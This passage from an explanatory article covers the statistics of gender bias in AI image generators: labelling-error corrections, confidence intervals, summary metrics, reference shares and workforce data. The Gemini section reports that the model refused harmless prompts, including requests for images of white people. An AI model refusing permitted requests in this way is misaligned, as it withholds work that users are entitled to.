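Teo and colleagues argue that these errors cast doubt on earlier work, because some methods for making generators fairer had reported relative improvements of only 0.32% to 2.35%. This concern is reasonable but probably overstated, because if the same program labels the images from two generators with the same error rates, the errors only shrink the difference between their shares by the factor a + b − 1. When the team re-evaluated one method, the share of the more common gender fell by 4.7 points without correction (from 72.7% to 68.0%) and by 4.8 points with it (from 73.8% to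 69.0%). Labelling errors matter more when a study compares a generated share with an outside figure, such as a workforce share, that doesn't contain the same errors.

### Error rates from photographs

The correction requires a and b. Published rates usually come from photographs of real people. For example, Seshadri and colleagues cite an accuracy of over 95% for CLIP on a set of face photographs. Generated images may be easier or harder to label than real photographs.

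Rates from photographs worked well in the tests by Teo and colleagues, who measured them on celebrity portraits and then checked them against the hand-labelled generated images. The rates differed by less than one percentage point for CLIP on Stable Diffusion faces, and by at most about two points for the classifiers on StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. The conditions were favourable, though, because the two older generators were trained on the same collection of celebrity portraits and the Stable Diffusion prompts asked for faces.

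The more varied images of Lyu and colleagues gave a different result, with CLIP labelling only 90.15% of women correctly. The two teams used different versions of CLIP, and Teo and colleagues converted the images to greyscale first, so the type of picture may not explain the whole difference. Still, a researcher who borrowed the portrait rates for these images would get a worse answer than with no correction. Suppose the true share is 30%. With the error rates for the varied images, the program reads 28.8%. Correcting with the portrait rates gives

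(0.288 − 0.025) / (0.998 + 0.975 − 1) = 0.27, or 27%,

which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

The safer approach is to label a random subset of the study's own images by hand and estimate a and b from it. The value of b matters most for occupations with very few women. A reading of 4.9% corrects to 2% if b is 97%, but to 3% if b is 98%. Rates may also differ between occupations, since a surgeon's cap and mask hide cues that a receptionist's clothes don't. In such cases it may be simpler to check by hand every image that the program labelled as a woman and a sample of the rest.

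### Discarded images

The correction covers only labelled images. Girrbach and colleagues kept about 2.3 million of their 3.2 million images, or 71%. If the discarded 29% had a different gender balance from the rest, the generated share would not describe the full set.

Suppose a study discards 29% of its images, and 30% of the remaining images show women. If all the discarded images showed men, women would make up 0.71 × 30% = 21.3% of the full set. If they all showed women, the share would be 21.3% + 29% = 50.3%. Without further information, the share could therefore lie anywhere between about 21% and 50%. In general, if a study discards a proportion d of its images and a proportion g of the remaining images show women, the limits are (1 − d)·g and (1 − d)·g + d.

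These limits are too wide for most purposes, because many of the discarded images showed nobody and so had no gender to count. The team discarded 302,829 images that showed people but nobody with a recognisable gender. In a sample of these, they found figures in shadow, tiny or blurred people, isolated body parts, infants and non-human creatures. If only these images count as missing, they make up about 12% of the total, and the range narrows to between 26% and 38%.

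The losses also differed greatly by type of prompt. By the paper's counts, 94% of the occupation images passed the filters, but only 62% of the activity images did. For a share of 30%, the worst-case range is about 28% to 34% for occupations and 19% to 56% for activities. The results on everyday activities, the study's main contribution, therefore depend much more on which images the filters removed.

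Leaving out pictures of a woman and a man together has a more predictable effect. It moves the share of women away from 50%, because each of these pictures adds one woman and one man to the count. In a set with 24 pictures of one woman, 56 of one man and 20 of a woman and a man, leaving out the last group makes the share of women 24 out of 80, or 30%. Counting people instead of pictures gives 44 women out of 120, or 37%.

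Some studies discard images less visibly, by replacing them. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) describes a hand-labelled set of 2,500 images in which the researchers regenerated every image that an annotator was unsure about or the annotators disagreed on. The final set has exactly 100 images per prompt for each model, and the annotators agree on every label, but it represents only images that are easy to label. Calculating the limits would require knowing how many images the researchers replaced. Vandewiele and colleagues do report their number, 68 out of 15,000, which is too few to change their overall results.

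### The limits of two categories

The formula assumes that every figure is either a woman or a man. Teo and colleagues show that it can be extended to more categories by replacing the single equation with a set of equations, with one error rate for each combination of true and assigned label. Obtaining reliable labels for more than two categories is much harder than extending the formula.

Girrbach and colleagues repeated their labelling with "nonbinary" as an extra option. InternVL2-8B chose it for 332 of 5,675,715 detected people, about one in 17,000, which the researchers considered too few to analyse. This count is weak evidence of what the image models can draw, because it also depends on how readily the labelling model uses the word. Lyu and colleagues, who used human annotators, had a category for cases such as non-binary people, but their published percentages for men, women and unusable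 images add up to 100, which leaves none for that category.

The objections to judging gender by appearance would remain even with a better labelling model. Seshadri and colleagues write that sorting people into two genders by appearance perpetuates stereotypes, and that inferring non-binary gender from appearance risks misrepresenting a marginalised group. Relying on stereotypes can also distort the counts of women and men. If a labelling model recognises women mainly by long hair and make-up, it will count a short-haired woman without make-up as a man. If an image model then began to draw women in more varied ways, it could appear to draw fewer of them.

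Clothing can have a similar effect. Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed the clothes of ambiguous figures from blue to pink and found a much weaker association with men inside the vision-language models. The experiment measured the models' internal activity, so it doesn't show how many labels would change.

Girrbach and colleagues mention earlier research that compares images from different prompts without assigning a gender to anyone. This method avoids the objections to labelling, but it doesn't produce a percentage of women to compare with labour statistics.

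## Calculating the share and its margin of error

If 10 of 100 images of surgeons show women, 10% is an estimate of the model's true share, which is the percentage of women it would produce if it ran the same prompt with the same settings endlessly. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true share. If many researchers each generated a new batch of images and calculated an interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true share.

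### The interval for one occupation

The textbook interval for a proportion p from n labelled images is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For 10 women in 100 images, the 95% interval is 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.03, or 4.1% to 15.9%. This formula works badly for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%, and both are common in this field. If no image shows a woman, the share p is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, even though the model might draw a female surgeon in a larger sample.

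Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examined the same problem for language models' test scores, where each answer is right or wrong instead of each image showing a woman or a man. In their simulations with 100 answers, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

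(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 10 women in 100 images, the Wilson interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. It extends further above 10% than below it because the true share cannot be less than zero. The table shows both intervals for a measured share of 10%. The last column gives the upper limit when none of the images shows a woman.

| Images | Women | Textbook interval | Wilson interval | Upper limit if there are no women |
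|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | −3.1% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 16.8% |
| 50 | 5 | 1.7% to 18.3% | 4.3% to 21.4% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 3.6% |
| 500 | 50 | 7.4% to 12.6% | 7.7% to 12.9% | 0.7% |

The last column uses an exact method, which is easy to check by hand. If the true share were 16.8%, the chance of getting 20 men in a row would be 0.832²⁰, or 2.5%, which is the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% interval. So 20 images without a single woman are still compatible with a model that draws a woman about one time in six. (The Wilson formula gives a slightly lower limit, 16.1%.)

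Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many images. More images don't reduce labelling errors, though, so an interval from 500 images can be narrow and still miss the true share.

### Summary measures

Most studies cover dozens of occupations and condense the results into one number. Suppose a model generates 100 images for each of three occupations, and 10% of the engineers, 70% of the teachers and 100% of the nurses are women.

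| Occupation | Generated share | Distance from parity | Share of the more common gender | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10% | 40 points | 90% | 0.47 |
| Teacher | 70% | 20 points | 70% | 0.88 |
| Nurse | 100% | 50 points | 100% | 0.00 |
| Average | 60% | 36.7 points | 86.7% | 0.45 |

The distance from parity is |g − 50|, and it averages (40 + 20 + 50) / 3 = 36.7 points over the three occupations.

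A mean absolute deviation is also an average of distances, but its value depends on the point they are measured from. Measured from parity, it is the same 36.7 points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, give the version measured from the average of the groups. Here that average is 60%, so the deviation is (50 + 10 + 40) / 3 = 33.3 points. A model that drew 90% women for every occupation would score 0 on this version but 40 on the version measured from parity.

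The skew measure is the average share of the more common gender. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BioPro*, calculate it as

Skew = average over occupations of max(F, M) / C,

where C is the number of images per occupation, in their case 100. If every image has a label, the result is simply 50 plus the average distance from parity, or 86.7% in the example. Lin and colleagues tested five occupations stereotyped as male and five stereotyped as female. FLUX.1-dev scored 93.2%, so its average distance from parity was 43.2 points. Their method for reducing bias lowered the score to 67.8%, or 17.8 points from parity.

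Entropy measures how unpredictable the gender of the next image is. For a proportion p of women it is

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when every image shows the same gender. Entropy changes slowly near parity and quickly near the extremes. Moving from 50% to 40% women lowers it by only 0.03, while moving from 10% to 0% lowers it by 0.47. It therefore rewards a developer much more for adding a few women to an all-male occupation than for evening out a moderate imbalance.

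Of these measures, only the average share shows which gender is more common. A model with 90% female engineers and no female nurses would have the same distances, skew and entropies as the one in the table.

### Pooled shares

The average share, by contrast, can hide bias because skews in opposite directions cancel out. If a model draws only male engineers and only female nurses, its average share is 50%, which looks balanced, but its average distance from parity is 50 points, the maximum.

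An overall share near 50% can hide large differences between professions. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested commercial models in July and August 2025 with 75 prompts and one image per prompt. Overall, Runway's Gen-4 produced 46.7% men and Amazon's Nova Canvas 48.6%. Gen-4 produced 96% men for stereotypically male professions and 4% for stereotypically female ones, compared with 64% and 37.5% for Nova Canvas. Nova Canvas had the highest score of the 13 models (0.73) and Gen-4 the lowest (0.08) on a scale based on distances from parity in these two groups, where 1 is best.

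Entropy has the same problem if a researcher pools the images before calculating it. In the three-occupation example, the pooled share of 60% has an entropy of 0.97, while the average of the three separate entropies is 0.45. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) uses an entropy-based measure for 92 professions and reports both the pooled and the averaged values, because the two can differ.

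### Why chance makes models look biased

Distances from parity also have a less obvious flaw. A model that draws women and men equally often will rarely split a batch exactly in half. With 20 images it might give 12 women or 7, and both count as distance because the absolute value ignores direction. The errors therefore add up instead of cancelling out. The average distance for a perfectly balanced model is:

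| Images per occupation | Average distance from parity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.3 points |
| 20 | 8.8 points |
| 50 | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points |

With n images per occupation, a perfectly balanced model's share will differ from 50% by an average of about 40 / √n percentage points. Testing more occupations doesn't reduce this average, because distances above and below 50% both count as positive and don't cancel out. The same model will therefore look more biased in a study with 20 images per occupation than in one with 100. On the skew measure, a perfectly balanced model would average about 54% with 100 images, not 50%. On Contreras's score, with 25 images in each group, it would average about 0.84 instead of 1, so Nova Canvas's 0.73 was about 0.11 below the best realistic result, not 0.27.

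The inflation is largest when the true share is near 50%. If the true share is 10%, the share measured in a batch of 100 images will almost never cross 50%, so errors in the two directions cancel out. Chance therefore has little effect on the scores of very skewed models, but it can hide much of the progress of a nearly balanced model.

Lum and colleagues proved that mean absolute deviation and several similar measures are inflated in this way. They were studying how a model's accuracy varies between groups of people, but the argument also applies to occupations. For squared distances the inflation has a simple size, since it equals the sampling variance, and a researcher can subtract it. Applied to parity, the corrected squared distance is

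(g − 50)² − g(100 − g) / (n − 1).

Suppose 12 of 20 images show women. That is 60%, or 10 percentage points from parity. The squared distance is 100 and the correction is 60 × 40 / 19 = 126, which leaves −26, so these images are no evidence of a departure from parity. With 300 women in 500 images, the correction is only 4.8, and the corrected distance is √95.2, or 9.8 points. To summarise many occupations, a researcher should average the corrected squares, including the negative ones, and then take the square root.

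The bootstrap, a common way to calculate intervals, makes this problem worse because it repeatedly draws new samples from the images already collected, which adds a second round of random variation. For a balanced model with 20 images, this nearly doubles the average squared distance, from 125 to 244. Lum and colleagues propose a "double-corrected" estimate that removes the effect of both rounds.

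### Images that share a template or seed

All the intervals so far assume that the images are independent. This assumption holds for a claim about a single prompt if every image uses a new seed, but not for a claim about "surgeons" or "attorneys" in general, because all the images from one template share the effect of its wording on the gender split.

The four attorney templates tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 40.1% women but ranged from 9.4% to 65.1%. If all 2,000 images were usable and independent, the 95% interval would be about 38% to 42%, but a fifth template could easily fall far outside that range. Treating the four templates as a sample of the many possible wordings gives a standard error of 11.5 points. With only four observations, the multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96, so the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 77%.

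Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a formula for such clustered data, again for language model tests:

SE = √(SE₀² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs in the same cluster).

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is 1 if image i shows a woman and 0 if it shows a man, and s̄ is the overall proportion of women. The extra term is close to zero if the images in a cluster are no more alike than any others, and each cluster counts as one observation if all the images in it are identical. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction is also unreliable when there is little data.

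Adding more images per prompt soon stops narrowing the margin of error. If true shares average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, four prompts with 500 images each give a standard error of about 10 points. Spreading the same number of images over forty prompts, with 50 each, reduces it to about 3.3 points.

Shared seeds cause a similar problem. Lin and colleagues used seeds 0 to 99 for every prompt. If the noise from seed 17 tends to become a female figure, it may do so for both the banker and the teacher, so ten occupations with the same 100 seeds may contain less information than 1,000 unrelated images. For comparing two prompts, however, the overlap is useful, because the seed's influence partly cancels out of the difference. The standard error of a difference is

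√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where r is the correlation between the results. With standard errors of 5 points each, the difference has a standard error of 7.1 points if r is 0 and 5 points if r is 0.5.

Results from very few seeds are also hard to reproduce. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes in generated images, the correlation between scores from one seed and scores from another was only 0.62. Averaging scores over three seeds raised the reliability to 0.83, which may be enough for comparisons across a large benchmark but not for the share of women in one occupation.

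A practical solution is to resample whole prompts. The researcher draws as many prompts as the study used, at random and allowing repeats, and keeps all the images from each drawn prompt together. They calculate the share, repeat the draw and calculation several thousand times, and take the range containing the middle 95% of the shares. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of values in generated images, does this with 5,000 resamples of its 160 scenarios. The method needs a reasonable number of prompts. Four templates allow only 35 combinations, and for the attorney they give an interval of about 18% to 60%, much narrower than the 4% to 77% above.

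If the claim is about occupations in general, the researcher should resample occupations. If it covers only a fixed list of occupations, the researcher should keep the same list in every repeat and resample only the prompts or images within each occupation.

### Testing many occupations

Many studies also test whether each share differs from 50%. At the usual 5% threshold, a balanced occupation has up to a 5% chance of looking biased. With 30 balanced occupations, the chance that at least one looks biased can reach 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

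The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With confidence intervals for 30 occupations, it raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 3.14. For 100 images per occupation and a share near 50%, this widens the margin of error from about 10 to 16 percentage points. There is then a 95% chance that all 30 intervals contain their true shares.

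Hammad and Sowah list 119 p-values for 30 prompts and four models without correcting for multiple tests, and 110 of them are below 0.05. The corrected threshold would be 0.05 / 119 = 0.0004, and nine of the 110 are above it, with p-values from 0.002 to 0.035. The p-values also match tests on 100 images, although the paper describes 50 images for each occupation and model. A 62% majority gives p = 0.021 with 100 images but 0.12 with 50. The paper's main finding holds despite both problems, because many of its results are as extreme as 100% male chief executives.

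A non-significant result doesn't show that a model's results are balanced. Contreras found no significant difference between Nova Canvas's results for stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions (p = 0.89), but the difference was 26.5 percentage points. With about 25 images per group, a simple 95% interval for that difference runs from about zero to more than 50 points.

### Measures that OpenAI has published

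Developers can test their own products on a larger scale than outsiders can afford. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) reported three gender measures for GPT-4o's image generator and the older DALL-E 3. The prompts asked for individuals, such as "a doctor", or groups, such as three construction workers.

| Prompts and model | Women | Entropy | Prompts with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
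| Individuals, DALL-E 3 | 14% | 0.17 | 35% |
| Individuals, GPT-4o | 21% | 0.27 | 46% |
| Groups, DALL-E 3 | 35% | 0.82 | 95% |
| Groups, GPT-4o | 44% | 0.95 | 100% |

OpenAI calls its entropy measure "skew", although a high value means balance, the reverse of the skew measure in *BioPro*. For individuals, a pooled share of 21% women would give an entropy of 0.74, far above the reported 0.27, which suggests that OpenAI averaged the entropy over prompts. Most prompts must therefore have produced almost only men or almost only women, rather than about one woman in five.

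The last column supports this. It gives the percentage of prompts that produced more than one gender in 20 attempts, so GPT-4o produced the same gender every time for 54% of the prompts for individuals. This measure is an easily understood test for total uniformity but a poor test for balance, because a prompt counts as mixed whether it produces one woman in 20 images or ten. A prompt with a true share of 5% women would count as mixed 64% of the time. Labelling errors can also make results look mixed. At the 2.5% error rate for men that Teo and colleagues measured for CLIP, 40% of prompts that produced only men would appear mixed. OpenAI doesn't describe its labelling method, so it is unknown how much labelling errors affect its figures.

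All three measures were closer to balance for GPT-4o than for DALL-E 3, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4o was less biased on these prompts. The strength of that support depends on the number of prompts, which the card omits. With 100 prompts, the rise from 35% to 46% would have a margin of error of about 13 points if the two results were independent, so chance could explain it. With 1,000 prompts, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The card also doesn't break down the results by occupation, so readers cannot tell which prompts produced mostly women or compare the results for any occupation with its workforce.

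OpenAI called entropy and the frequency of mixed results key metrics for its future progress. But its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, don't report these metrics or any other measure of gender balance. Both focus on whether the products block harmful images. The 2025 figures cannot show whether the newer models are more balanced, so outside researchers have to measure that themselves.

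## Choosing a reference: parity, the workforce or people's expectations

The share of each gender in generated images counts as biased only relative to a reference, so researchers need to justify the reference they choose. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) surveys papers from 2022 to 2025 and finds that most give little or no justification for their target share. It suggests using "bias" for a measured disparity and "fairness" for an ideal that the researcher has to justify.

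Suppose 22% of working surgeons are women. The table compares several possible results with the workforce and with parity. The workforce gap is the share of women in the generated images minus their share of the workforce, so a negative number means the images show too few women by that standard.

| Women in the images | Workforce gap | Distance from parity |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | −10 points | 38 points |
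| 22% | 0 points | 28 points |
| 36% | +14 points | 14 points |
| 50% | +28 points | 0 points |
| 70% | +48 points | 20 points |

Women make up 22% of the workforce, so a model that matches the workforce is 28 points below parity. When the share of women in the images is between 22% and 50%, moving it closer to one reference moves it further from the other. Below 22%, the images show too few women by either reference, so a result of 12% counts as biased whichever one is used.

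### Equal numbers

Parity fits a prompt that contains no information about gender. If a user asks for "a surgeon" and the model nearly always draws a man, the model is adding something the user didn't request. Parity also requires no labour statistics. In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) test a method for steering Stable Diffusion and assume that equal proportions are desirable.

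The main objection to parity is that it ignores how many women and men do the job. Someone who took the pictures as a guide to the profession would conclude that surgery already had as many women as men, and might overlook a real imbalance. Smith and colleagues add that a model can produce a 50/50 split and still serve one group badly, for instance if the women all look alike.

### The current workforce

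Matching the workforce has the advantage of accuracy. The experiments with altered search results showed that viewers partly treat pictures as evidence about the world. A set of images with 22% female surgeons would not mislead them about the share of women in surgery. Accuracy matters most for images people use as information, such as textbook illustrations.

But today's workforce reflects past barriers as well as people's choices, and images that match it may help to keep it that way. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025) argue in *Aspirational Affordances of AI* that shared images and stories influence which futures people can readily imagine for themselves. Repeated pictures of women in caring roles can narrow what a girl imagines becoming, even if the pictures are statistically accurate and respectful. They call this an "aspirational harm" and stress that it depends on the viewer and the circumstances,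 so a count of images cannot establish it. Their argument gives a reason to show more female surgeons than the workforce has, but it doesn't show that 50% is the right share.

Researchers who use this reference must also choose which country's workforce to use. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) grouped occupations by the share of women in Finland, and notes that some would belong in a different group in another country. In its test, the image generator Ideogram drew women in 98.3% of images for occupations that are more than 90% female. That result agrees with the Finnish workforce but is 48 percentage points above parity. Even within one country, researchers must match their prompts to official job categories.

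### Deliberate over-representation

A third possibility is to show an under-represented group more often than its share of the workforce would imply, or even more often than parity would. *Fair Diffusion* suggests doing this temporarily, for example in advertisements, to draw attention to discrimination. Its authors also hope that images of women and men in jobs dominated by the other gender will encourage young people to follow their interests.

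The case is strongest if earlier images were lopsided. Suppose someone has seen 1,000 pictures of surgeons, 10% of which showed women, and will see 1,000 more. Women would have to appear in 34% of the new pictures to bring the total to 22%, and in 90% to bring it to 50%.

There is no agreed way to set the target or to decide when the correction should end. Friedrich and colleagues themselves decline to argue for any particular proportion. Fazelpour and Magnani also warn that promoted role models can be narrow. In their example, an AI career adviser encourages girls to enter science by showing them successful women, but all of the women followed the same path and thrived in male-dominated workplaces, so the girls still see only a small range of possible futures.

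### Gemini and the importance of context

Google's chatbot Gemini drew complaints in February 2024 because Google had added diversity to its images without regard to context. Three weeks after the image feature launched, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for images of white people. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke". Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

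In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He said the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts.

The episode is weak evidence against diversity in images from neutral prompts. The complaints were mainly about ethnicity, and the worst images came from prompts with a specific historical setting. Raghavan still defended showing a range of people for prompts such as "football players" or someone walking a dog. A similar distinction applies to gender. "A surgeon" leaves the choice of reference open, while "a surgeon in an army hospital in 1860" specifies a time and place with almost no female surgeons. A rule that adds women to both prompts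 in the same proportion would repeat Google's mistake.

### A score for stereotypes only

Distance from parity treats a model that draws 90% men and one that draws 90% women as equally biased. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, argue that only one of these results is a stereotype of doctors, because the familiar stereotype is that doctors are men. Their stereotype score is

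max(0, generated share of the stereotyped attribute − real share of that attribute).

For surgeons, the stereotyped attribute is being male, and in the running example 78% of real surgeons are men. If the images show 88% men, the score is 88 − 78 = 10 points. If they show 50% men, the difference is −28 and the score is 0. For a job stereotyped as male, the score is therefore the workforce gap with its sign reversed and negative values set to zero.

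A model that generated mostly female doctors would be biased under this definition, because the split is far from even, but the images would not be stereotypical, because they don't exaggerate a common belief about doctors. In a similar case from the paper's results, FLUX.1-dev generated men in 31.6% of images for prompts asking for an Indian person, compared with a real share of 51%. Its score for the stereotype "man" is 0, even though more than two thirds of the images show women. Stable Diffusion 2 generated men in 78.5% of images for the same nationality and scored 27.5 points.

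The definition requires deciding in advance which attribute is the stereotype and knowing its real share. Dehdashtian and colleagues had ChatGPT propose the candidate stereotypes. They took the real shares from census data and other statistics where they could, but treated attributes such as traditional clothing as a personal choice and set the real share at 50%. A score based on an assumed 50% measures something different from one based on a census.

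The most important assumption is that the workforce's actual gender split is acceptable. A model that draws 95% men for a job that is 95% male scores 0, so the score cannot capture the harm that Fazelpour and Magnani describe. A model that draws only female surgeons also scores 0, so researchers should report the signed workforce gap alongside the score.

Because the score is never negative, chance also inflates it. If a model's true share of female surgeons is exactly 22%, its score with 100 images will average about 1.7 points instead of 0.

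### What people say they want

These arguments concern what images ought to show, and users may have other views. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) surveyed 719 people in the United States, representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first estimated 15 statistics, such as how many out of ten firefighters are men. Six concerned the categories in the study: CEOs, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners (apparently meaning kindergarten teachers), thieves and terrorists. The other nine disguised the study's purpose.

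Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated images for one of the six categories. Every image showed ten people, and the number of women ranged from 0 to 10. The number of women rose from image to image for half of the participants and fell for the other half. Each participant chose the image whose gender balance they found appropriate.

In every category, the average choice leaned clearly away from parity, towards the gender participants believed was in the majority. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, it did not differ significantly from their average estimate of reality. For CEOs, nurses and terrorists, it was closer to parity than their estimate. The pattern was similar among women and men, and among people who scored low and high on a scale of sexist attitudes. Whether people saw the category as morally good or bad also made no clear difference.

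Individual answers varied more. The table gives the percentage of participants in each category who chose each kind of image. "Less lopsided" and "more lopsided" are relative to the participant's own estimate, with the same gender still in the majority.

| Category | Average estimate of men | Same as own estimate | Equal numbers | Majority reversed | Less lopsided | More lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
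| CEO | 80% | 18 | 5 | 16 | 43 | 12 |
| Firefighter | 82% | 32 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 37 |
| Nurse | 24% | 26 | 9 | 12 | 29 | 18 |
| Kindergartner | 21% | 30 | 3 | 8 | 21 | 33 |
| Terrorist | 85% | 24 | 3 | 13 | 23 | 32 |
| Thief | 73% | 26 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 31 |

(The remaining participants thought the category was evenly split or were wrong about which gender was in the majority.)

Overall, 26% chose exactly the share they had estimated, 5% chose equal numbers and 12% reversed the majority. Another 14% wanted only the majority gender, although they knew the category included both. They may have wanted a typical example rather than a representative group. Richter and colleagues regard the 26% as a minimum, because many other answers differed from the estimate by only one person out of ten, and some participants had probably forgotten their earlier answers.

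The paper concludes that users want images to reflect reality as they perceive it. This describes the averages well, but CEOs are an important exception. Adding up the relevant columns shows that 64% of participants wanted more female CEOs in the images than they believed exist. On average, they estimated about 20% women and wanted about 34%, which is almost halfway to parity. The study counts a choice as deliberate over-representation only if it reverses the majority, so it does not count someone who estimates 20% women and wants 40%. By the broader definition used above, over-representation was the most common preference for CEOs. For firefighters, 28% of participants wanted more women than they had estimated and 37% wanted fewer, a disagreement that the average does not show.

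Other research on preferences is also mixed. In the 2015 image search study, Kay and colleagues found that people rated results more highly when the genders matched the occupation's stereotype. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, interviewed 17 people in the United States, who often felt that stereotyped images were closer to what they expected. But in 153 comparisons between original images and images from prompts rewritten to reduce stereotypes, the participants preferred the rewritten version 47% of the time and the original 43%. The rewriting also changed clothing, settings and ethnicity, so this result is only weak evidence about gender alone.

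Expectations have another weakness as a reference, because they depend on beliefs that may be wrong and that images can influence. If pictures of mostly male surgeons lower people's estimates of how many surgeons are women, a model that matches those estimates will appear unbiased partly because of the earlier pictures. Richter and colleagues say their results do not settle what is right. They think designers may put an ideal ahead of users' preferences, but should then state openly which values they chose.

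### Stating the target and the tolerance

Some technical papers leave the choice to others. *FairGen* (2025), which presents a method for producing any chosen mix of people, declares the definition of a fair mix out of scope. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, build the choice into their system. The user selects equal shares, real-world statistics or a custom target, and the system records that target and checks the images against it. Their tests mainly concern skin tone, but the same measure works for gender. It adds up the squared differences between the generated and target shares. With 12% female surgeons, the error is

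(0.12 − 0.22)² + (0.88 − 0.78)² = 0.02

for a workforce target of 22%, and 0.29 for a target of 50%.

Choosing a target still leaves open how close a model must come to it. Smith and colleagues argue that anyone claiming to have made a model fair should set a tolerance in advance and account for measurement uncertainty. *Fair Diffusion* treats 46% to 54% women as fair. With 100 images per occupation, a perfectly balanced model would fall outside that range by chance about 37% of the time, compared with about 7% for 500 images.

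## Comparing generated shares with labour statistics

A researcher who uses the workforce as the reference needs to know what percentage of the people in each occupation are women. For the United States, the usual source is Table 11 of the Current Population Survey, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics updates every year. It lists hundreds of occupations with the number of workers and the percentage who are women. The 2025 table has 73,000 surgeons, of whom 25.9% are women. If 12% of a model's surgeons are women, the workforce gap is

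g − w = 12 − 25.9 = −13.9 percentage points.

The same images have a gap of −10 points when compared with the 22% that Gupta and Brown took from the 2023 table. The gap depends mostly on which labour figure the researcher subtracts.

### Where the workforce figures come from

The percentages are estimates from a survey. Interviewers collect answers from about 54,000 households a month, according to the Census Bureau's *Source and Accuracy Statement, CPS School Enrollment Supplement*. The survey covers only civilians aged 16 and over, so this table has no workforce share for the prompt "a soldier". The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week or worked in their own business.

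The table also has no percentage for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers. Gupta and Brown compared their images of florists with a 2023 figure of 65% women for floral designers. The 2025 estimate for that occupation was 49,000 workers, so the table shows a dash and nobody could repeat the comparison with the newest data. The table has no percentage for physicists, actors or fashion designers either.

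Figures for occupations just above the cut-off are imprecise. If the 54,000 households contain about 65,000 workers, each worker represents roughly 2,500 people, and the 73,000 surgeons correspond to about 30 surgeons in the monthly sample. Many households stay in the survey for several months, so the annual figure might rest on about 100 different surgeons. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is more than the difference between 22% and 25.9%.

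Most comparisons treat the workforce share as exact. To include its uncertainty, the researcher can use the earlier formula for the standard error of a difference, with r = 0 because the survey and the images are independent. With 12 women in 100 images, the standard error of g is 3.2 points. Combining this with the rough estimate of 4.4 points for w gives the gap a standard error of 5.5 points and a 95% interval from about −25 to −3 points. The images still underrepresent women relative to the workforce, but the size of the shortfall is very uncertain. For registered nurses, with 3.5 million workers, the survey error is small enough to ignore.

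The figures for judges are more worrying. Gupta and Brown put the share of women at 34% for 2023, while the 2025 table puts it at 50.5% of an estimated 57,000 judges, magistrates and other judicial workers. The profession is very unlikely to have changed that much in two years. Sampling error probably explains much of the difference, and averaging several years would give a steadier reference for occupations this small.

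### Matching the prompt to a job category

The everyday words used in prompts don't always match the official categories in the table. "A nurse" is easy to match to "Registered nurses", but several other common prompts have more than one plausible match or none. The figures below are for 2025.

| Prompt | Possible category | Workers | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | Janitors and building cleaners | 2,341,000 | 36.2% |
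| Cleaner | Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 1,392,000 | 86.4% |
| Scientist | Life, physical and social science occupations | 1,858,000 | 49.4% |
| Scientist | Chemists and materials scientists | 106,000 | 31.1% |
| Scientist | Medical scientists | 102,000 | 55.6% |
| Painter | Painters and paperhangers | 485,000 | 11.1% |
| Painter | Artists and related workers | 302,000 | 59.9% |
| Babysitter | Childcare workers | 1,106,000 | 93.2% |

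Suppose 45% of a model's cleaners are women. Compared with janitors, the images show too many women, with a gap of +8.8 points. Compared with housekeeping cleaners, they show far too few, with a gap of −41.4 points. Pooling the two categories gives

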